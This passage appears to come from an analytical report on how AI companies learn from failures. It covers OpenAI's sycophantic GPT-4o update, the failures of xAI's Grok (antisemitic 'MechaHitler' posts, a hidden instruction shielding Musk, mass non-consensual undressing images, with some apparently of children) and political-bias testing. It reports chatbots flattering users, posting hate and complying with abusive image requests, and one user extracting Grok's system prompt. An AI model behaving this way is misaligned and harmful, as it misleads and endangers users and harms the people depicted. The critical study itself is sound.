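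"Better use" could mean using the signals more carefully, and OpenAI never promised to stop using them. The company told the Journal that it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it "overly agreeable". But GPT-4o had reached the top of LM Arena after training on what users preferred, and a person who worked on the model remembered the resulting rise in usage as "a 'wow' bump". An employee who read Altman's memo would have known that he wanted to repeat that kind of success. The memo would have been a good place to mention the limits that the company had learned to put on user feedback, but the published excerpts don't include any.

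### What staff took from it

Turley's team seems to have drawn a fairly narrow lesson. The Times reports that the company's main takeaway from HH was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, and it did build them. They were useful, but they won't catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's promise to trust testers' impressions was meant to help catch such faults, but there is no public example of the company keeping it.

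Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said that after he gave an internal presentation in June on protecting vulnerable users, colleagues told him at lunch or on Slack how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. This more encouraging account suggests that people felt able to show that they cared about the problem. But Heidecke is an executive, and employees who thought his team was doing too little would have been less likely to tell him.

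Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was much more critical. She said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had raised concerns about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, when a companion app called Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, so she didn't learn about the risk from the company's response to the April update. But her account shows that OpenAI had been warned about the danger long before it had a sycophancy test.

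Many of the employees who spoke to the Times did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Most companies would punish staff for unauthorised interviews, so their anonymity doesn't show that they were afraid to raise problems internally. In December, some employees asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release, and executives overruled them, according to the Journal's sources. The employees may have been worried about quality rather than safety, but OpenAI had promised seven months earlier to take such doubts more seriously.

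## Whom did xAI blame for Grok's failures?

OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong decision about GPT-4o but didn't say who had made it. Leaders at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were quicker to assign blame. In less than a year, they had to explain four failures of their chatbot, Grok, and they blamed a new employee, an unauthorised edit, old code and, twice, the users. Grok replies publicly on X, Musk's social network (formerly Twitter), so xAI's employees could watch each failure as it happened.

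### A new employee

In February 2025, an X user asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when deciding who spread the most disinformation on the platform. One was to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who ran its engineering, confirmed the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said an employee had added it to the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

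Babuschkin was more forgiving in other replies. He wrote that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that "people make mistakes". He admitted that xAI's code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported.

That admission undermines the remark about culture. If the reviewers looked at the change and let it through, people who had presumably absorbed xAI's culture made the same error as the newcomer. The newcomer would then arguably pass Reason's substitution test. The admission is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the employee hadn't asked anyone, unless Babuschkin meant that the employee submitted the code for routine review but never checked whether the idea was acceptable.

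A good postmortem would have asked why the employee expected the change to help. They may have misunderstood xAI's culture, as Babuschkin thought. But they may also have guessed, from watching colleagues, that hiding public criticism of Musk would please him, in which case they were acting in line with the culture.

Babuschkin thought "the system is working as it should", because anyone could read Grok's prompt and users had caught the problem. He had a point about openness, since the instruction might have stayed in a secret prompt for months. But users caught it only after it went live. One person had changed what Grok told everybody, and the review meant to prevent that had failed.

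### An unauthorised edit

Grok failed again three months later, in May, when it began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification to the prompt. Whoever made the change had got around the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person.

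This time the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

The fixes xAI announced in May were better than anything Babuschkin had offered in February. He had treated the February episode as a newcomer's misunderstanding, which access controls wouldn't fix. If xAI had instead asked how one employee could rewrite the prompt unnoticed, it might have tightened the controls before May. Blaming the person was also fairer in May, because even a just culture lets a company punish someone who deliberately evades a review. Employees still couldn't tell from the announcement whether xAI had punished anyone.

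### Users, then old code

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company updated Grok's public instructions to say it should not shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in one hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

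xAI's first statement gave no cause. The company said it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted it, and it thanked X's millions of users for helping it to find and correct problems quickly, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. Musk then offered an explanation. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, and that xAI was dealing with it, according to CBS News.

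Late that Friday, xAI posted a much longer explanation on X, from Grok's account rather than under an executive's name, and apologised for "horrific behavior". xAI said the root cause was an update to "a code path upstream" of the chatbot, and that the update had been active for 16 hours, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update brought back code xAI had retired, which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts it read on X.

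The most useful part of the explanation concerns the instructions themselves, and Willison (2025) reproduced it on his blog. xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments in which researchers take out one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault disappears. Removing a line from a prompt takes seconds, whereas OpenAI would have had to retrain GPT-4o to test each of its suspected causes. xAI identified three instructions as the culprits:

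- Grok should tell it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to match the earlier posts in a thread, even when those posts were hateful.

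Both Musk and xAI thought that Grok had been too ready to go along with users. Musk's post on its own implied that users had exploited this tendency, but xAI's later account revealed that the company's own instructions had told Grok to match whatever tone it encountered. An engineer who had worked on the prompt would have noticed that Musk didn't mention those instructions.

The apology is quite a good learning response, but it has weaknesses. xAI said that an "unintended action" had given Grok these instructions (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Employees can't learn from that phrase who acted or why the new checks hadn't stopped them. Perhaps the checks covered the prompt but not the code that assembled it.

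xAI also insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If it meant only that the update hadn't altered the model, this is plausible. But none of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, and a different model might have followed them by being merely rude. Czopek thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions to another model.

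The company called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. By its own account, though, this was the third time in five months that a change to Grok's instructions had gone live without proper approval or by accident. Later that month, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had launched its next model without publishing a safety report. Such a report wouldn't necessarily have caught a fault in the prompt, but employees could see that the embarrassment hadn't made the company more careful about documenting its tests before a launch.

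### Users again

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so any user could tag Grok under a photograph and ask for changes. By the end of the month, many were asking it to undress women without their consent. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January (about three a second), and that 23,000 appeared to show children. The Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports these estimates.

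The first xAI employee to respond handled the complaint well. When a user wrote on 1 January that offering the feature without protecting children was irresponsible, the employee thanked him and said the team was looking into stronger guardrails, CNN's Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Two days later, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety account added that X would permanently suspend offenders and work with the police.

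X restricted the tool only later, first by limiting image generation to paying customers. Critics saw this as charging for abuse, although paying customers are easier to identify. X then blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but only where such pictures are illegal. The Post's reporters found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app.

Musk was right to blame users. A person who asks for a sexual picture of a child is far more culpable than someone who types an offensive prompt to see what happens. But blaming users doesn't explain why Grok complied. Musk attributed that to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said sometimes produced something unexpected, and he said xAI fixed such bugs immediately.

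Users needed hardly any hacking to get Grok to undress people in images. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told the Post that such requests had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's recollection, but it would be strange for a bug that frequent to go unfixed for more than half a year. The technology to prevent it also existed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. He acknowledged that this uses computing power, slows the answers and makes the model refuse some harmless requests.

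### The warnings xAI already had

Before the failure, safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the Post's sources. One of CNN's sources said staff at X had also taken their concerns about Grok's inappropriate content to Musk. In June 2025, an X post about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views.

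The companies' structure made such warnings easy to lose. People on X's safety teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, and they had little control over what Grok posted. xAI's own AI safety team, meant to prevent major harms such as the building of cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring", and that at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. There's a respectable case for his view, since overcautious models can be irritating, as Google's Gemini was. But the employees at that meeting heard the owner complain about restrictions, and the public soon criticized Grok for having too few.

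Staff could also see what Musk measured. The Post reports that after returning to xAI in May 2025, he championed a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. A scandal can raise usage figures like this one and so look like a success. Grok's average daily downloads for 1–19 January were 72% higher than in December, and Musk boasted in posts about its place in the app charts while criticism was growing. Schein's list of embedding mechanisms begins with what leaders measure, so he would expect these posts to teach staff more than a warning to users did.

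### What staff said

Some xAI employees had doubts about the company's direction months before the image scandal. In the spring of 2025, xAI asked the team that trains Grok on human feedback to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. Several employees told the Post they were alarmed and wondered whether the company would now produce anything that attracted users. xAI had originally told people on several teams to skip such material so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but it had changed that rule by the summer.

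Two former employees were harsher when Field (2026) interviewed them a month after the image scandal for The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* The first said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that many colleagues were disillusioned by the focus on sexual content and the disregard for safety. The second said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," and that Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship.

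If many engineers believed that, it would show directly what they had learned from Musk about raising problems. But Field was quoting one anonymous person who had left, and he didn't connect the quote to any particular failure. Field also said that engineers pushed their changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. xAI had promised in May 2025 to strengthen its reviews of prompt changes. Field may have been describing an earlier period or changes other than prompts, so we can't conclude that xAI broke its promise, but it's worth investigating whether it did.

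Both men also had a complaint unrelated to safety, that xAI was only trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The departures as a whole are even harder to interpret. By mid-February, half of the 12 founders had left, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had just bought xAI, which gave employees with shares the money to start their own companies. Jimmy Ba, the founder who led research and safety, thanked Musk and promised to remain "a friend of the team", according to Fortune (2026). Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X in the week of the Hitler posts, but she had reportedly been planning to leave for months.

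Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, who led work on product safety, reasoning safety and Grok's personality, announced in early December that they were leaving. The undressing craze started in late December, so they can't have decided to leave because of how Musk handled it.

### xAI's replies

xAI replied to CNN's questions about the images with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies". It did not answer the Post's detailed questions either. Musk described some of the February departures as a reorganisation to make the company faster, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. He had told staff at a meeting that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones, Fortune (2026) reported in March.

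After the image scandal, xAI advertised several safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build models that detect abuse and protect children, and one for a manager to deal with the police. If xAI filled these posts, that was a more substantial response than anything Musk said. But the organisation chart he published in February didn't include a safety team.

Musk defended not having a separate safety department. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, he wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that such departments often exist only to reassure outsiders. He said Tesla and SpaceX make safe cars and rockets without a large one. His argument has some force, because Google's fairness reviewers seem to have had little power over product teams. But even when everyone is responsible for safety, employees with a warning need to know whom to tell, and X's staff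 had already found that they didn't know.

### The engineer who says xAI fired him

On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX. He had joined xAI's post-training team in 2024 and later led its research tooling. According to his complaint, as reported in TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026), Kim repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and after the "Hitler debacle" he worked to reassess Grok's political bias. He says he planned to present his findings in the week of 15 September 2025, but Ba called him in and told him that they should "go [their] separate ways".

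If the allegation is true, xAI fired an engineer for trying to learn from its worst public failure. No court has ruled on it yet. Kim is seeking damages, and the companies did not immediately respond to reporters, as The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* also noted.

The former employees The Verge interviewed blamed Musk, but Kim's complaint alleges that Musk told xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. According to Kim, Ba said that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene. The two accounts may be compatible, since Musk could have insisted on testing for dangers such as weapons while objecting to limits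 on sexual or offensive content. In that case, what staff learned about safety would depend on which kind of risk they worked on and who their manager was.

Kim's case also suggests that farewell messages, including Ba's friendly goodbye to Musk, are poor evidence of what departing employees think. On 3 October 2025, Kim announced on X that September had been his last month at xAI and praised the systems he had helped build. Nothing in the post suggested that he would later claim the company had fired him for raising safety concerns.

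### Would an engineer own up?

Suppose an xAI engineer realises that her edit has made Grok say something terrible, and nobody else knows yet. She could take some comfort from Babuschkin's response in February 2025. He said that people make mistakes and that xAI loved everyone on the team, and he didn't announce that he had fired anyone. In that respect he resembles Watson at IBM. But in the story, Watson spoke to the young executive in his office, whereas Babuschkin told the public that the employee had come from OpenAI, which was probably enough for colleagues to identify them, and suggested that they didn't yet belong. Another engineer from OpenAI would have particular reason to keep quiet about her mistake.

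By July xAI was using less personal language, such as "unintended action," that didn't humiliate anyone. But it didn't publicly thank an employee for coming forward in any of the four episodes. Users discovered the February instruction, and managers had heard the warnings about undressing long before they acted. An engineer at xAI therefore has no example like the one at Google, where thousands of people applauded a man who described an outage he had caused.

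Her decision might also depend on the kind of mistake. If her edit had made Grok refuse harmless requests, she could report it knowing that Musk hated such refusals and would want them fixed. If it had made Grok too permissive, she would have to ask Musk for a restriction just after he had complained about restrictions. Engineers who reasoned this way would report overcaution promptly but delay reporting permissiveness, so xAI's leaders would come to believe that Grok's main problem was censorship.

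## Do leaders' politics decide what counts as a bias failure?

Engineers at xAI had reason to think that Musk would welcome reports of some faults more than others. This matters most for political bias, because people disagree about whether an answer is faulty. For example, executives may disagree about whether a chatbot is biased if it says that tax cuts rarely pay for themselves.

A leader's politics could shape the company's list of failures in four steps:

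1. The leader has a view of what a fair answer looks like.
2. Managers turn this view into test questions and into guidelines for the people who rate the model's answers.
3. Raters record answers that depart from the guidelines as failures, and nobody looks closely at the answers that match.
4. Engineers retrain the model or edit its system prompt until the recorded failures become rarer. The leader concludes that the model is now more neutral.

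This can happen without anyone lying, and everyone after the first step may be doing careful work. Schein would also expect staff to learn from it, because they can see which answers their leaders measure and complain about.

### One hundred answers, two lists of failures

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 100 political questions. Sixty are about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. The other 40 are factual questions on which most experts agree but one of the two main parties disagrees with them. One executive thinks neutrality means treating the parties equally, while another thinks it means agreeing with the experts wherever they have a consensus.

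| Type of answer | Number | Equal treatment of parties | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values question, both sides get equal space | 50 | Pass | Not tested |
| Values question, answer favours one side | 10 | Fail | Not tested |
| Factual question, answer states the consensus | 25 | Fail | Pass |
| Factual question, answer gives both parties' claims equal weight | 15 | Pass | Fail |
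| Total failures | | 35 | 15 |

No answer appears on both lists. The executives' fixes would also conflict. Retraining the model to give both parties equal weight on every factual question would reduce failures of equal treatment from 35 to 10, but increase failures to agree with the experts from 15 to 40.

The obvious compromise is to require equal treatment on values and accuracy on facts, which gives 25 failures. This is probably better than either definition alone, but someone has to decide which questions are factual. Whether carbon dioxide warms the planet is a factual question and whether to tax it is largely about values, but whether a carbon tax would eliminate many jobs is harder to classify. An executive's politics can easily affect how they classify it.

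### Musk and Grok

xAI is the clearest case because Musk complains about Grok in public. He criticised it for "parroting legacy media", Fortune (2025) reported, and in July 2025 he said he was working on fixing its tendency to be too "woke". PolitiFact described programmers working under his direction to remove "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" from its replies.

The company's guidelines seem to have reflected his view. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing Business Insider, reports that xAI told internal reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. This second-hand summary doesn't say whether the reviewers had similar instructions for conservative topics. If they didn't, they would have found mostly left-wing mistakes however carefully they worked.

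According to Fortune, one user said Grok told them that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. That answer fails the test of equal treatment, but a reviewer looking for "woke ideology" would have had no reason to record it.

To measure the effect of xAI's changes, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper found that xAI had repeatedly altered the public version of Grok to favour conservative positions, often after Musk complained. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on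 social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Musk's views influenced what xAI tried to fix more than what Grok actually said. *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, by Francis, quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticised Musk every day.

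Musk may well have been right that Grok leaned left. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter essay, reports that on contentious political questions Grok was the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. A leader with strong political views can notice a real bias that his colleagues overlook, but he is less likely to notice when the correction has gone too far. The Times found that xAI reversed some changes only after Grok had made extreme or offensive statements.

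### Meta and Google

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it made the broader claim that the big AI models all lean left, according to The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*. The article treats this as a surrender to a long conservative campaign. It cites a Republican Party chairman who explained in 1992 that his side complained about the media for the same reason coaches "work the refs", to get friendlier decisions later.

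Meta's claim was convenient for the company, but it also had decent evidence behind it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In one, David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the models answered left of centre. In another, the software company Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements in 2025, and every model scored left of centre.

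Google and its critics agreed on what Gemini had drawn but not on what had gone wrong. Critics blamed the ideology of Google's staff, whereas the company described a tuning error. Both explanations can be true, because people with strong views about diversity can also make tuning errors, but each calls for a different fix. If Gemini draws modern footballers of several races and medieval Vikings as white, Google can consider the problem fixed, but a critic who objects to any tuning for diversity would not.

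In WXXI News' *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), AI scholars said there was no proof that anyone had intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. That counts against the claim that Google did this on purpose, but staff with similar politics may still have failed to notice answers that matched their own views.

### A commercial reason to find "woke" bias

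On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave companies selling AI to the US government a financial reason to adopt the critics' diagnosis. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to be honest about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

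The order describes Gemini's pictures without naming Google, and blames them on training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Its two other examples of bias are also left-wing. At the signing, Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). After that, an executive who called a similar failure a tuning error would contradict an important customer.

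The order's two principles resemble the two definitions in the invented example, so they can conflict in the same way. The order doesn't specify which should prevail when a party disputes an established fact. But if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the system.

In December, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle but drops the order's phrase "such as DEI", which makes the principle sound more even-handed. Agencies must ask vendors to give users a way to report outputs that violate either principle. They may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticised the office for allowing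 vendors to evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened the rules in autumn 2026. In its new contract clause, the agency drops most references to the principles, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, and asks vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said she didn't understand that term.

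The Pentagon, by contrast, issued a memo dated 20 October that gave its buyers standard wording for enforcing the principles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that vendors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. Lyskawa (2026) warned in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly.

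The pressure may also reach companies that sell nothing to the government. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that secretly distort their models' outputs for ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The FTC asked for public comments, and EFF told it to withdraw the proposal. The government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth", according to the summary of Noble and Tsukayama (2026), *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the agency has no test that separates an honest mistake from deliberate steering.

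None of these documents requires a conservative chatbot. But under this administration, a vendor probably has more to lose from an answer that officials consider woke than from one that leans right. The New Republic points out that the government gave xAI a place in its AI purchasing programme a couple of months after Grok praised Hitler.

Whatever his own politics, a chief executive also has a reason to announce to customers that his model is neutral, because people find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports this result from a 2026 experiment on warnings about bias. Researchers told some participants that Sam Altman had donated to many Democrats, and others that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. ChatGPT then tried to correct participants' misconceptions about economics.

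### OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves

A published test could limit a leader's influence, because outsiders could see how the company had defined bias. OpenAI described one in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

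- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on calm questions but worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions made their answers less objective than angry conservative ones did, so the conservative complaint had some basis.

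OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The test covered American English and left out answers that relied on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce bias.

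Anthropic published its test a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to defend a Democratic health policy and another to defend a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped equally well with both. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

| Model | Even-handedness |
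|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's comparison, even though Meta had announced it with a complaint about other models' bias. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt it had recently updated to ask for even-handed behaviour, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Still, Claude didn't come first, as it presumably would have if Anthropic had rigged the test. Anthropic also published the questions and the grader's instructions, so rivals can rerun the test.

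The more basic weakness is that each company chose the definition, trained its models towards it and then used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. The models graded consistently, but they could still both be wrong, since two models trained on similar text may share a bias. Comparing paired answers also can't detect an error that appears in both.

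### What independent researchers found

Human judges avoid some of these problems. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. Participants first said which side they were on for each issue. The researchers defined the most neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping that approval equal.

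Every issue had an answer that both sides approved of at high rates. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best, and the gap in approval between the sides was under 5% on average. People's approval of these balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their side. Default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Grok's did not, though they leaned left on some issues and right on others.

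People can approve of an answer that is inaccurate, and the study deliberately left out purely factual disputes. Andrew Hall, who studies how users perceive political slant, likewise says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that what users think is neutral may be factually wrong, and that neutrality is "not a panacea".

Questionnaires have a different weakness, because their results depend on how the test is given. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass, a popular 62-question test, to eight small models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, using 300 variations and 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results considerably. A model that answered at random would score in the centre on average,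 so a leader could present a centrist score as proof of neutrality even if the model's answers had nothing to do with the questions.

Grok was the most left-wing model, one of the most even-handed, or the only one of five that didn't lean liberal, depending on the test. Some of this variation reflects real change, because the researchers tested different versions of Grok. But an executive who wanted to reach a particular conclusion about its bias could have chosen from several respectable tests.

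A model can also have a slant that none of these tests would pick up. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to analyse policy documents with the same detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude identified the safety and oversight provisions in a Biden-era rule on which countries could get advanced American AI, but Grok described the rule mainly as an export control. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. An agency could buy a model that had passed every neutrality test and still get summaries that left out major parts of a policy.

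### Did companies act only under pressure?

Conservatives can fairly object that AI companies ignored left-leaning bias until someone pressed them. Researchers had been finding it since at least 2023, and in March 2024 Sergey Brin still couldn't explain why Google's model leaned left. OpenAI published its test 11 weeks after Trump's order, although it said the work had taken months. It had also held feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design*.

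This objection applies less well to Anthropic. It says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and it began reporting bias assessments in February 2025, five months before the order. Free Systems also reports that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-wing slant in almost all models. If so, companies could have found the bias earlier by asking members of both parties.

Liberals object that the new pressure creates its own bias, and Grok's shift to the right on economic questions is some evidence for this. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told WXXI News that companies might offer "anti-woke" chatbots with fewer safeguards to win government business. A company can stop complaints about left-wing answers by making its model fairer or by moving the answers to the right until officials are satisfied.

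Both objections can be correct, because leaders who overlooked one bias may overlook the opposite one when their incentives change. Stray and colleagues found a few issues on which most models' usual answers leaned conservative. A company whose leaders believe bias always runs left would probably not look for such issues. It could guard against this by having people who disagree with the chief executive write half of the test questions.

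### Which bugs are safe to report?

No employee of these companies appears to have said publicly which political bugs are safe to report. The former xAI employee who said that people survive there by "shutting up" was talking about Musk's wishes in general.

Other evidence suggests that xAI's staff don't always keep quiet. The company asked more than 200 of them to let it record their faces while they talked to colleagues, so that it could train Grok on facial expressions. Tangermann's *Leaked Documents Show xAI Employees Were Alarmed* reports that internal documents and Slack messages show some were alarmed. One asked, "Could my face be used to say something I never said?" But they were worried about their own faces, and an employee might raise that concern and still not tell Musk that Grok had become too conservative.

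A company could find out by planting ten left-leaning errors and ten right-leaning ones in a test version of its model. If its staff reported nine of the left-leaning errors and only three of the right-leaning ones, they would have either missed the others or decided that their leaders didn't want to hear about them. Anonymous interviews might reveal which.

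## How do companies respond when families sue over a suicide?

Some families have sued AI companies, claiming that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide or helped someone prepare to kill. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people had filed more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, shootings and other harms to chatbot users before September 2026, mostly about ChatGPT. Leaders who face such a suit have to find out what went wrong, but anything they say about it may help the family's lawyers.

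### What a lawsuit does to candour

In American courts, plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it. If a chief executive tells a reporter that his company knew its safeguards were weak, the jury may hear about it. Plaintiffs can also demand emails and Slack messages in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers therefore tend to check public statements closely. California's law on accidents keeps expressions of sympathy out of court but not admissions of fault. This helps explain why companies often say they are heartbroken but rarely say why the failure happened.

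Even repairing the product can hurt a company in court, because plaintiffs can sometimes use a later repair as evidence that the product was defective. Federal courts don't allow this, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't cover strict liability claims, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was. Some of the suits against OpenAI in California's courts make such claims.

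If a company's lawyers run an internal review, plaintiffs may never see it, because communications made to obtain legal advice are privileged. Plaintiffs can still ask witnesses about the underlying facts. But the company may lose the privilege if it shares the review widely, so the engineers who most need its lessons may not get to read it. Google's engineers, by contrast, circulate their postmortems as widely as is useful. Aviation keeps its accident inquiries separate from liability, but AI companies have no such arrangement.

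Publishing a model's rules also carries a risk, because it helps lawyers make arguments that would be harder to make if the rules were secret. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to stop taking her medication. Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec makes copyright a firm limit but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

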